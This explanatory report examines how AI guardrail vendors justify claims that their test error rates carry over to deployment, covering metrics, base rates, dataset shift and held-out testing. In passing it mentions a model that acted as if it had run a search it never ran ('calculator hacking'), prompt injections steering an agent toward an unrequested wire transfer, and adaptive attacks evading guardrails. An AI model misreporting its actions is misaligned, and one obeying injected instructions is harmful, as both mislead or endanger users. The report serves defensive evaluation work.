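# How safety tool vendors justify claims that their evaluations match deployment conditions

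## Guardrails and the claims made for them

A guardrail is software, separate from an AI model, that screens the model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions. It blocks anything that breaks the rules or flags it for human review. Companies use guardrails with customer-service assistants, coding agents and public chatbots to catch things such as requests for weapon-making instructions, leaked card numbers or commands hidden in emails. The company that builds a guardrail is its vendor, and the organisation that uses it with its own users or agents is the deployer. A laboratory that builds a guardrail for its own model is both.

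Deployers choose between guardrails partly on the test results that vendors publish. A score is useful to a deployer only to the extent that the guardrail errs about as often on the deployer's own traffic as it did in the test. This carry-over is called transfer. A realism claim is a statement or hint that a test result predicts performance in real use.

### One request, step by step

OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* documents a program that scores guardrails against labelled conversations. It includes an example in which a user asks an assistant for the weather in Tokyo.

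The question first goes through an input filter. In Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running AI models, the filter checks the text against all the deployer's active policies in parallel to save time, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. A policy is a written rule defining a violation, such as a ban on hate speech or a list of topics that a bank's assistant must avoid. If a check flags the text, the user gets a prepared refusal and Bedrock discards the main model's work.

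In OpenAI's example, the weather question passes, and the main model proposes both a call to a weather tool and a wire transfer of 100,000 to a recipient the user never mentioned. An action check, which compares proposed calls with what the user asked for, should flag the transfer. Check Point's *AI Agent Security Evaluation*, a guide for the security firm's customers, describes a similar check for tool calls unrelated to the conversation so far.

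Such a call can arise from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the system reads, such as a web page or an email. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model give content it is meant to refuse. Meta calls both "prompt attacks" in its documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a small classifier that covers both. Amazon now offers agent builders jailbreak detection and injection detection as separate API calls (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026).

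An output filter then checks the answer, "It is 22°C in Tokyo". Bedrock returns it unchanged, masks sensitive details or replaces the whole reply with a prepared message.

Not every deployer runs all of these checks. An input filter catches a bad request early. An output filter lets the main model try to answer a bad request safely, and blocks the answer only if it breaks the rules. Meta makes this point in its model card for Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA reproduces, and adds that in some internal tests input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but also increased refusals more.

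### Vendors, and where they publish

Some vendors release guard models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Current examples include Meta's Llama Guard 4, Google's ShieldGemma 2, IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The vendors' claims usually appear in a model card, a technical document published with the model that lists its intended uses, test scores and limitations.

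Cloud companies sell guardrails as services, including Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Google's Model Armor. Amazon publishes service cards, which AWS's *Responsible AI* describes as a single place for a service's intended uses, limitations and design choices. Amazon's performance figures for Bedrock Guardrails, however, appear on a product page and in blog posts.

Security firms make up much of the rest of the market. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory updated in November 2026, lists 17 products. Several have changed owners. Lakera Guard, for instance, is now Check Point AI Guardrails. These firms publish mostly in product documentation and on blogs.

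Laboratories that guard their own models report on the model and its safeguards together, in a document that OpenAI and Anthropic call a system card. Meta's equivalent, the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), concludes that the model's safeguards "reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI". This claim covers a whole product in use, whereas a model card would typically give error rates for one classifier.

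### The error rates

To test a guardrail, testers run it on examples with known correct labels and count its mistakes. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guard models this way on 79,331 prompts from four public datasets. Here is their result for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, scaled to 1,000 prompts (rounding brings the total to 1,001).

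| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 460 | 88 | 548 |
| Safe prompts | 209 | 244 | 453 |

The usual measures all come from these four cells:

- The **false negative rate** is the share of unsafe prompts that got through: 88 of 548, or 16%.
- **Recall**, which vendors also call the detection rate, is the other 84%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of safe prompts that the guardrail flagged: 209 of 453, or 46%.
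- **Precision** is the share of flags that were right: 460 of 669, or 69%.
- **F1** combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.76 here. It is high only when both are high.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all decisions that were right, 70%. Balanced accuracy averages recall with the share of safe prompts correctly let through, so that the larger class does not dominate.

The 46% figure reflects the test material as well as the model, because all the safe prompts came from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, whose labels are based on an automatic toxicity score. Precision also needs caution because it depends on the base rate, the share of traffic that should be blocked, which was 55% in this test and is far lower in most products.

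Most guardrails compute a score and act when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also stops more innocent requests. Qwen3Guard instead assigns one of three labels, including "controversial". Harsh and colleagues counted controversial prompts as unsafe. When they counted them as safe, recall fell from 84% to 47% and precision rose from 69% to 89%. The table's figures imply that the false positive rate would drop from 46% to about 7%. The model and the prompts were the same both times, so a recall figure is incomplete without the cut-off and the false positive rate.

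Changing a detector's threshold can also have little effect on its detection and false positive rates. The security firm NeuralTrust tested its jailbreak detector in July 2026 on 21,600 prompts, half of them attacks, and reported results at three thresholds. Detection rose from 91.2% at the strictest threshold to 92.5% at the most lenient, while false positives rose from 2.1% to 2.7%.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. NeuralTrust's detector reached 0.991. But a deployer has to run the detector at one threshold, and the AUC does not give the error rates at that threshold.

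### How sure a test can make anyone

Each of these rates is an estimate from a sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. For a rate p measured on n independent examples, a common approximation is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n).

NeuralTrust measured its 2.3% false positive rate, at the middle threshold, on 10,800 benign prompts, which gives an interval of roughly 2.0% to 2.6%. Results on small subsets are much less certain. The firm's detector for indirect prompt injection caught 81.1% of attacks planted in pages that a browser agent reads, but the test included only 53 such attacks, so the interval runs from about 70% to 90%. Google's internal test set for ShieldGemma 2 has about 500 examples for each harm policy, according to the *ShieldGemma model card*. At that size, a measured rate of 80% would have a margin of error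 of about 3.5 points either way.

The formula fails when a test finds no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. The rule of three covers this case. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate.

NeuralTrust reports that its injection detector raised no false alarms on about 3,200 rows of benign agent traffic. The upper bound on the false alarm rate is 3/3,200, or about 0.09%. An agent platform that screens a million tool results a day could therefore see about 900 false alarms daily and still be consistent with this result.

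The rule of three assumes independent trials, but rows from the same session in an agent log resemble each other. If the 3,200 rows came from 160 sessions, and rows within a session tended to pass or fail together, the bound would be closer to 3/160, or nearly 2%. Both the interval and the rule of three account only for chance in sampling from one pool of examples, and neither measures whether a deployer's traffic resembles that pool.

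### The wording of the claims

Vendors range from flat statements about customers' live traffic to numbers that leave the reader to supply the connection.

Lakera makes the most direct claim. Its guide for prospective customers lists what a successful evaluation of Lakera Guard typically achieves, including a false positive rate of "~0.1% on your production data". One of the guide's four phases is titled "Test real-world accuracy". The 0.1% describes evaluations that went well, after the customer has chosen a policy with help from Lakera's staff. To confirm this rate, a customer would need about 3,000 benign requests without a single false alarm, by the rule of three. The list also includes a figure for delay (under 150 milliseconds) but none for missed attacks, where Lakera promises "comprehensive protection" instead.

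In a product announcement, Lakera (2025) reported false positive rates "as low as 0.1-0.2%" after tuning its models to a customer's data, and described its test material as "representative workloads across industries". In the guide for its agent product, Check Point tells customers to expect a false positive rate of less than 0.5% "at production scale, with calibration".

Datadog, a monitoring company, bases its claim of realism on its data. It trained and tested its AI Guard product on simulated attacks combined with anonymised records from its own internal agents. It says of the records, "Real traffic samples captured realism." NeuralTrust claims "zero false positives on realistic benign agent traffic". "Realistic" is a weaker word than "production" and leaves open how closely the test traffic resembles production traffic.

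Amazon only implies that its evaluation results hold in deployment. On its product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS says the service is "helping customers block up to 88% of harmful multi modal content", meaning text and images. This wording presents the figure as a result customers get, but the page names no dataset and gives no false positive rate. In a post on the AWS News Blog, AWS attaches the same 88% to "accuracy", which is a different measure from the share of harmful content blocked. AWS reports in *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) that a new version improves recall by more than 15% "according to our tests", but it is unclear whether that means 15 percentage points or 15% of the old figure.

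IBM Research's model card, *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, reports a safety F1 score of 0.79 on "out-of-distribution" benchmarks, a term that normally means data unlike the training data. Readers may take this as a sign that the model copes with unfamiliar traffic. The benchmarks are public datasets such as HarmBench and ToxicChat, and scores on individual sets range from 0.44 to 1.00. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* also reported that earlier Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, an outside leaderboard from researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

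Other vendors do not claim that their evaluations match deployment conditions. Google warns in the ShieldGemma model card that its training and evaluation data "might not be representative of real-world scenarios". Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 achieved 69% recall and an 11% false positive rate on English text, using an "in-house test set". Hugging Face repeated these figures when the model launched. Meta omits comparisons with competitors' models, explaining that they follow different safety policies.

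Sorted by the evidence behind them, the claims fall out as follows.

| Evidence offered | Claims |
|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | IBM Research: F1 of 0.79 on "out-of-distribution" datasets |
| Held-out test set (examples kept out of training) | NeuralTrust: 99.8% detection of indirect prompt injection |
| Realistic data | Datadog: records from its own agents; NeuralTrust: no false alarms in about 3,200 rows |
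| Customer's own configuration | Check Point: advice to measure error rates under the policy meant for production |
| Production telemetry (records from live traffic) | Lakera: about 0.1% false positives; Check Point: below 0.5% |
| Outside testing | IBM Research: six of the top ten places on GuardBench |
| Internal tests on undescribed data | AWS: recall up by more than 15% |

The table omits Amazon's 88% because the product page gives no evidence for it. Lakera and Check Point are listed under production telemetry because their figures refer to customers' traffic, but neither guide gives the number of customers, the number of requests or the period covered.

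## What it means for a test to match deployment

A vendor tests a guardrail in one setting, and a deployer runs it in another. The two settings can differ in five ways: the inputs, the base rate, the policy used to assign labels, the behaviour of attackers, and the system around the guardrail. A mismatch in any one of these can mislead the deployer, even if the other four match.

### Inputs

Suppose a vendor tests a guardrail on short questions, and a law firm then runs it on questions with a long contract attached. The share of harmful requests, the rules, the attackers' methods and the software all match the test, and only the input length differs.

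A change in prompt length alone can make a guardrail fail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal states instead of its text.

The simplest kind of probe scores every token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the scores over the whole prompt, so a long prompt can dilute the signal from a harmful passage. Say a harmful passage of 20 tokens scores 1 per token and everything else scores 0. The average is 0.5 in a 40-token prompt but 0.001 in a 20,000-token prompt, which is probably too low for any usable threshold. The team's own designs use the highest-scoring token or stretch of tokens instead. An existing design that weights tokens by learned importance had the opposite problem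 and flagged too much on long prompts.

### Base rate

Take a guardrail with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and assume that both rates carry over perfectly. The share of its flags that are right still depends on the base rate, written here as π:

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

On a benchmark where half the items are harmful, a guardrail that catches 90% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of acceptable ones is right in about 99% of its flags (0.45/0.455). If the same guardrail screens a million requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, it catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests but also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the figure drops below 1%.

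| Base rate | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Acceptable, blocked | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 7.2% | 64,800 | 7,200 | 9,280 | 87.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

All rows are per million requests. The 7.2% comes from *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guardrail for Taiwan, which reports that share of its real-world data as unsafe. Natural base rates are therefore not always tiny.

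How much the low precision matters depends on how the deployer handles flagged requests. If the guardrail blocks them automatically, the deployer may care mostly that it wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable requests. Those requests make up nearly the same share of total traffic in each of the bottom three rows. If human reviewers check the flagged requests, they see about eleven false alarms for every real violation in the 1-in-1,000 row.

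Better recall would barely help those reviewers. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, perfect recall raises precision from 8.3% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises it to 47%. None of this is visible in the AUC. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out in a similar example that precision varies more than tenfold with the base rate while the AUC stays the same.

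Benchmarks tend to resemble the top row of the table. In September 2026, the software company Red Hat ran a prompt-injection classifier on a benchmark with roughly equal numbers of safe and risky prompts. The classifier caught 82% of the risky prompts and flagged 2.3% of the safe ones, and 98% of the prompts it flagged were risky. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were risky and the error rates stayed the same, about 3.5% of the flagged prompts would be risky.

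Testers still have a good reason to use a balanced set. A random thousand requests from the 1-in-1,000 deployment would contain about one harmful request, too few to estimate recall. Collecting 300 harmful examples by random sampling would require labeling about 300,000 requests, so testers add harmful examples instead. Changing the balance doesn't in itself distort recall or the false positive rate, because each is calculated within one class, and a deployer can use them to recompute precision for its own traffic mix. But the added examples have to resemble the harmful requests the deployer gets, because a set of blatant ones would inflate recall.

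### Policy

In this hypothetical example, the test uses the same messages as deployment but different rules. Of 1,000 messages to a bank's assistant, 100 violate the vendor's policy. The guardrail flags 90 of those and 9 of the other 900, so it has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

The bank's own policy tolerates mild swearing, which accounts for 50 of the violations under the vendor's policy, 45 of them flagged. It also bans investment advice, which accounts for another 50 messages, none of them flagged. There are still 100 violations, so the base rate is unchanged, but recall is now 45% and the false positive rate is 6%. The guardrail flagged the same 99 of 1,000 messages in both cases, so the bank could not discover the problem by watching the flag rate.

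*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how a guardrail performed on a policy it was not built for. The benchmark tests whether guardrails let an AI agent do only what someone has authorised. For example, a refund is allowed under an active delegation and forbidden after the delegation is withdrawn. Qwen3Guard, which follows a fixed content-safety policy, let through all 80 authorised requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. A refund request contains no hate speech or weapons instructions, whether or not anyone approved it. The result is not much of a criticism of Qwen3Guard, which the researchers included as a control, but it would be a serious problem for a deployer who took a good content-safety score as evidence that the guardrail would block unauthorised payments.

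Public datasets differ in the same way. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit of several safety benchmarks in which the researchers changed labels that contradicted their own policy. They stress that the original labels were not necessarily wrong, since each dataset defines harm in its own way.

Some guardrails accept a policy written by the deployer, but they may not apply it reliably. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested guard models of this kind and found them competitive only at the benchmark's simplest level. Their performance fell sharply on policies whose rules depend on one another and on policies built around unfamiliar frameworks. A deployer with an unusual policy therefore needs to see the guardrail tested under that policy.

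### Attackers

Suppose a test contains ten jailbreak templates and the guardrail catches nine, for 90% recall. In deployment, an attacker tries all ten, sees which one works, and uses it for the next 90 harmful requests. The guardrail has now stopped 9 of 100 attacks, so its recall has fallen to 9%, even though every template the attacker used was in the test.

A fixed test doesn't capture how attackers react when the guardrail refuses them. Even an attacker who learns nothing from a refusal is more likely to succeed by trying again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

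Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, treats unfamiliar data and adaptive attackers as separate problems that need separate tests. The paper cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences. Kramár and colleagues found a similar split in their own results, where new probes handled long prompts better but did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. A vendor can therefore fix a mismatch in its test inputs without making its tool any more resistant to adaptive attacks.

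### The system around the guardrail

Updating a language model can change how a guardrail built on it behaves, even if the guardrail itself stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the language model with an updated release and ran the same prompts again. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

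Across 18 such comparisons, using 16 public model updates, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by half or more in one. The AUC never moved by more than 0.0058. Both can happen if an update raises every score by the same amount. The ranking of harmful and benign prompts stays the same, and so does the AUC, but more benign prompts now exceed the fixed threshold.

A probe is unusually exposed to this because it reads the internal states of the model that changed. Guardrails that read only text have other weak points, such as the code that interprets their answers. Jing and colleagues had a general-purpose model review requests and return a structured report. The system blocked all 80 forbidden requests, but it blocked 58 of them by default because the software could not parse the report. Only 10 of the 80 authorised requests got through. When the researchers forced the output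 into a valid format, keeping the same model and requests, 71 of the authorised requests got through.

### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians have names for some of these mismatches. Let x be an input and y its correct label, with y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for acceptable. Then p(x) describes how often each input occurs, p(y) gives the base rate of harmful inputs, and p(y|x) is the probability that a given input counts as harmful. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts mismatches, or shifts, by which of these change and which stay fixed.

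| Shift | Changes | Stays fixed | Respect | Effect on the error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y\|x) | Inputs | Both can change |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x\|y) | Base rate | Neither changes, but precision does |
| Concept shift | p(y\|x) | p(x) | Policy | Both can change, with the same flags |

The last column follows from the definitions. Here f(x) = 1 means that the guardrail flags x. The false positive rate is the probability that f(x) = 1 given y = 0, so it depends on the distribution of acceptable inputs, p(x|y = 0), and not on how common they are. Label shift doesn't change that distribution, but covariate shift usually does.

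Covariate shift and label shift are easy to confuse in practice because label shift also changes p(x). When a larger share of requests is harmful, more of the traffic looks harmful. A rise in messages about explosives might come from a new mining customer or from more people planning attacks, and telling which requires labelling the messages. The two cases call for different responses. The mining company's questions may raise the false positive rate, while more attackers of the usual kind would leave both error rates unchanged but increase the number of violations, both caught and missed.

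*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, since no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relationship between inputs and labels. The solution is new labelled examples, which for a guardrail means relabelling the test under the deployer's policy.

Attackers and system changes don't fit neatly into this scheme. Attackers change p(x|y = 1), the mix of harmful inputs, in response to f. A system update changes f itself and can leave the traffic as it was.

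### Realistic, representative, or predictive

Vendors cite "realistic" or "representative" test data as sufficient evidence that their evaluations match deployment conditions. These are different properties, and neither guarantees that test results will hold in deployment.

Realism is a property of a single item, which is realistic if it could pass for the real thing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) measures it by having a judge compare synthetic test transcripts with real ones and pick the more realistic. If the judge picks the synthetic transcripts half the time, it has no overall preference.

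Representativeness is a property of a whole test set. A set is representative if each kind of item appears in it about as often as in the deployer's traffic.

A test transfers if its results carry over to deployment. Whether they do depends on the guardrail as well as the data, so the same test can transfer for one guardrail but not another.

Real data can still predict badly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave after release. They studied models rather than guardrails, but the problem of applying a rate measured in one setting to another is the same. One forecast used "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. Another used a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, with the new model writing the next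 reply.

The researchers then looked at the kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the categories that both methods covered, the random sample predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, while the hand-picked prompts did so 54% of the time, not much better than chance. The hand-picked prompts were all real, but the way OpenAI had chosen them made them poor predictors.

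Random sampling wasn't enough either. The team's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and production environments. They estimate that if the environments had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

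An unrepresentative test can still work tolerably well. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Most of these chats are very short, and 3% of the sample contained only a greeting. The forecasts were still within a factor of about three of production rates on average, though they were much worse for the categories most closely tied to agents, which WildChat hardly covers. A factor of three is good enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but it may not be good enough for a deployer who wants to know whether 1% or 3% of customers will hit a false alarm.

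A test can be obviously artificial and still predict performance in deployment well. For example, a filter might mask payment card numbers by looking for 16 digits that pass the checksum built into such numbers, ignoring the surrounding words. A tester could generate valid numbers at random and insert them into meaningless filler. The result wouldn't resemble customer email, but the filter's recall should carry over to deployment, provided that customers space their digits in the same ways. The false positive rate would not carry over. About one in ten random 16-digit strings passes the checksum, so the number of false alarms depends on how many order and tracking numbers the deployer's customers send.

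A deployer choosing between two products might ask only that the one that does better in the test also does better in use. This weaker requirement can also fail. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) treats whether rankings transfer as the central question for agent benchmarks, and cites correlations as low as 0.32 between the rankings on different benchmarks.

### The vendor's argument in full

With these distinctions in place, the reasoning behind a realism claim can be written out.

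1. In the test, the guardrail had these error rates.
2. The test resembles deployment in the respects that affect error.
3. The deployed system is the one that the vendor tested.
4. Conditions will stay similar.
5. So the error rates will hold in deployment.

If the four premises are true, the conclusion is hard to resist. Any dispute has to be about a premise.

Vendors document premise 1 best, though its support is limited by the sample size and the quality of the labels. Premise 2 covers inputs, policy and attackers, and it must also cover the base rate if the vendor quotes precision, accuracy or F1, or predicts how many alerts a customer will see. Premise 3 covers the surrounding system, and a deployer can check much of it by comparing versions, thresholds and settings.

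Premise 4 is a forecast, and the conversations a model receives can change. Williams and colleagues list possible causes, including new applications, world events, new third-party tools and the time of year. In their data, the typical category of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between models. Some of that variation may reflect changes OpenAI made during that time, such as new system prompts. Either way, a test that matched deployment perfectly on launch day could be out of date within months.

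### What could support the second premise

Premise 2 is the hardest to establish. Measurement researchers discuss it in terms of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures, and external validity, the degree to which a finding holds for other people, places and times.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and separated several kinds of validity that closely match the distinctions above. Face validity means that a test looks right. Content validity means that it covers all the important parts of what it is meant to measure. Predictive validity means that it forecasts later performance. A vendor who calls test data "realistic" is claiming face validity, but a deployer needs predictive validity.

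Evidence for the predictive kind is thin. Bean and colleagues found that 53% of the benchmark papers offered some evidence of construct validity, 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and only 17% used any random sampling. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), which analyses 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, concludes that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes they are supposed to represent. Neither work is specifically about guardrails, but guardrail vendors share the same research culture and often use the same public datasets.

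Vendors might support premise 2 with several things that don't establish it, including the size of their dataset. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that neither a dataset's size nor its demographic balance can establish on its own that it is representative. They cite a 2018 study of pneumonia detectors whose performance varied between hospitals, apparently because the models could detect features specific to each hospital. The 79,331 prompts that Harsh and colleagues used have a similar weakness, since all the safe ones came from one dataset.

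Held-out examples are also weaker evidence than they sound. Mukundan and colleagues note that a random split of one dataset can leave the same quirks in both parts, and Fomin found that such splits overstate how well prompt-attack detectors generalise. Running the same test on every competitor doesn't help much either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on red teaming, argues that using the same procedure throughout is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement.

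The most direct support would be a random sample of the deployer's own traffic, labelled under the deployer's own policy. Such a sample would match the deployment's inputs, base rate and policy, at least for the period sampled. It wouldn't show how attackers would respond to the tool being tested, because the attacks in old traffic were aimed at earlier defences.

A vendor without access to the deployer's traffic can still make a causal argument. Mukundan and colleagues draw on Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's work on "transportability". Anyone applying a finding from one setting to another should list the relevant differences between the two and explain which relationships hold despite them. For a guardrail, the list might include prompt length, language, number of turns and the tools an agent can call. The vendor can then test each difference.

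Kramár and colleagues kept separate test sets for different kinds of traffic, four for false positives and five for missed attacks. The first group includes random long-context traffic and "hard negatives", which are harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The second includes multi-turn attacks and known jailbreaks. A deployer whose users mostly upload long documents would learn more from the long-context results than from an average over all nine sets. This approach depends on the vendor having thought of the differences in traffic that matter.

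A track record would avoid that weakness. If a vendor's test had accurately predicted error rates for previous customers, a new customer would have some reason to trust it even without knowing why it worked. Researchers call agreement with an accepted standard "criterion validity", and in some fields it can't be measured. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) does not assess it because no such standard exists for the risks it covers. It is easier to check for guardrails, because a deployer can have people label a sample of live traffic, including traffic that the guardrail let through, and compare the result with the vendor's figures. Williams and colleagues did the equivalent for models. They fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the production measurements, then published the forecasts that were wrong as well as those that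 were right.

Even a good track record only supports claims about deployments similar to the earlier ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration, and Mukundan and colleagues want explicit boundaries on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions. They think it may be possible to defend a description of the expected inputs for a well-defined workflow, but they doubt this for open-ended conversation, where each message depends on the user, the interface and the model's earlier replies. A vendor could plausibly defend a 1% false positive rate for English-language refund requests under a named policy. Claiming the same rate for production traffic in general would require evidence from a far wider range of deployments.

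## The argument from public benchmarks and held-out test sets

Vendors often justify the claim that their evaluations match deployment conditions by citing a guardrail's good score on examples it never saw in training. They reason that a guardrail that can handle unfamiliar test prompts should also handle unfamiliar prompts in deployment. Vendors get these examples by holding back part of their own data or by using someone else's published dataset.

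This argument works only if the guardrail has not trained on the test examples or close copies of them. The examples must also differ from its training data about as much as the deployer's traffic does. Their labels must follow the deployer's policy, and the vendor must have measured errors at a threshold the deployer would use.

### What an ordinary split measures

*HaloGuard1 Gen 4B*, the model card for a guardrail covering 46 languages, describes a typical held-out test. The developers divided 1,259,451 labelled prompts into 1,227,290 for training, 21,710 for evaluation during development and 10,451 for the final test. With that many test prompts, a measured accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of only about 0.6 points.

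But all the prompts come from one corpus, which the developers organised under a single scheme of 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories. The test shows how well the guardrail would do on more prompts from that corpus, but a deployer's traffic usually comes from a different source.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, measured how much an ordinary train-test split can mislead. Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails and tool results, and attempts to extract a password. The harmless ones include questions for chatbots and office emails from Enron.

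Fomin fed each prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and recorded the model's internal state at the end of the user's message. That state is a list of 4,096 numbers. A probe then multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

Fomin ran two tests. For ordinary cross-validation, Fomin shuffled the prompts, divided them into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Prompts from every dataset could therefore appear in both the training and test data. For the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin trained on every dataset except one, tested on that one, and repeated this for each dataset. Two password datasets shared a system prompt and counted as one, which made 17 rounds.

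The probe's AUC was 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. This means it ranked about 4 in 1,000 malicious-harmless pairs in the wrong order in the first test and about 88 in 1,000 in the second. Six of the datasets come with official test sets that their publishers keep separate from the training data. The probe's AUC on these was 0.997, so testing on them would not have revealed the drop.

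Fomin found the same pattern with probes on three other models.

| Model that the probe reads | AUC, ordinary split | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the drops as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model imply nearly 17.

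The effect is easier to see in the error rates. All the Enron emails are harmless, so every flag on one is a false positive. The Llama probe flagged 0.8% of them after training on other Enron emails, and 17.4% after training without any. A company that installed this probe to screen its email could expect something closer to the second figure, though the first is the one that an ordinary held-out test would produce. On Mosscap, a collection of password-extraction attempts, the share of missed attacks rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. (The two tests used different samples from each dataset, so the comparisons are approximate.)

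Accuracy barely fell on other datasets. On SafeGuard, it dropped 1.2 points, from 97.9% to 96.7%. The losses also depended on the model. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections planted in tool results, without having trained on any of them, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Both probes had scored nearly perfectly in cross-validation, so those scores did not predict which one would fail.

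### How a classifier can learn where a prompt came from

With the two password datasets counted as one, six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier can label the prompts in these datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from.

Every Mosscap prompt, for example, comes with the same system prompt, an instruction to protect the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A classifier could label the whole dataset correctly by flagging any conversation with that system prompt, without learning how people try to extract passwords. It could likewise learn that anything resembling an old office email is harmless. Both shortcuts raise scores on an ordinary split, because the same clues appear in the training and test data, but they stop helping when the dataset is held out of training.

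The dataset each prompt came from is easy to identify. Fomin trained a second classifier to do this. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same internal states, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks those states into more interpretable parts. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

On five datasets that mix harmless and malicious prompts, accuracy still dropped by an average of 12.5 points, so datasets with only one label don't account for the whole gap. Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts of this kind cause the gap. Deleting 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Seven remedies, including one that penalised the classifier for making datasets distinguishable, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Fomin suggests that the clues to a prompt's source partly overlap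 with the clues to whether it is dangerous, so removing one kind damages the other.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that leaving out a dataset can remove most of the examples of one kind of attack. Two datasets consist of plain harmful requests. Accuracy on them averaged 71% when Fomin left them out one at a time, and 45% when both were left out. The failure harms a deployer whatever its cause, but a vendor could fix this kind by adding examples of the missing attack.

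### How far the result reaches

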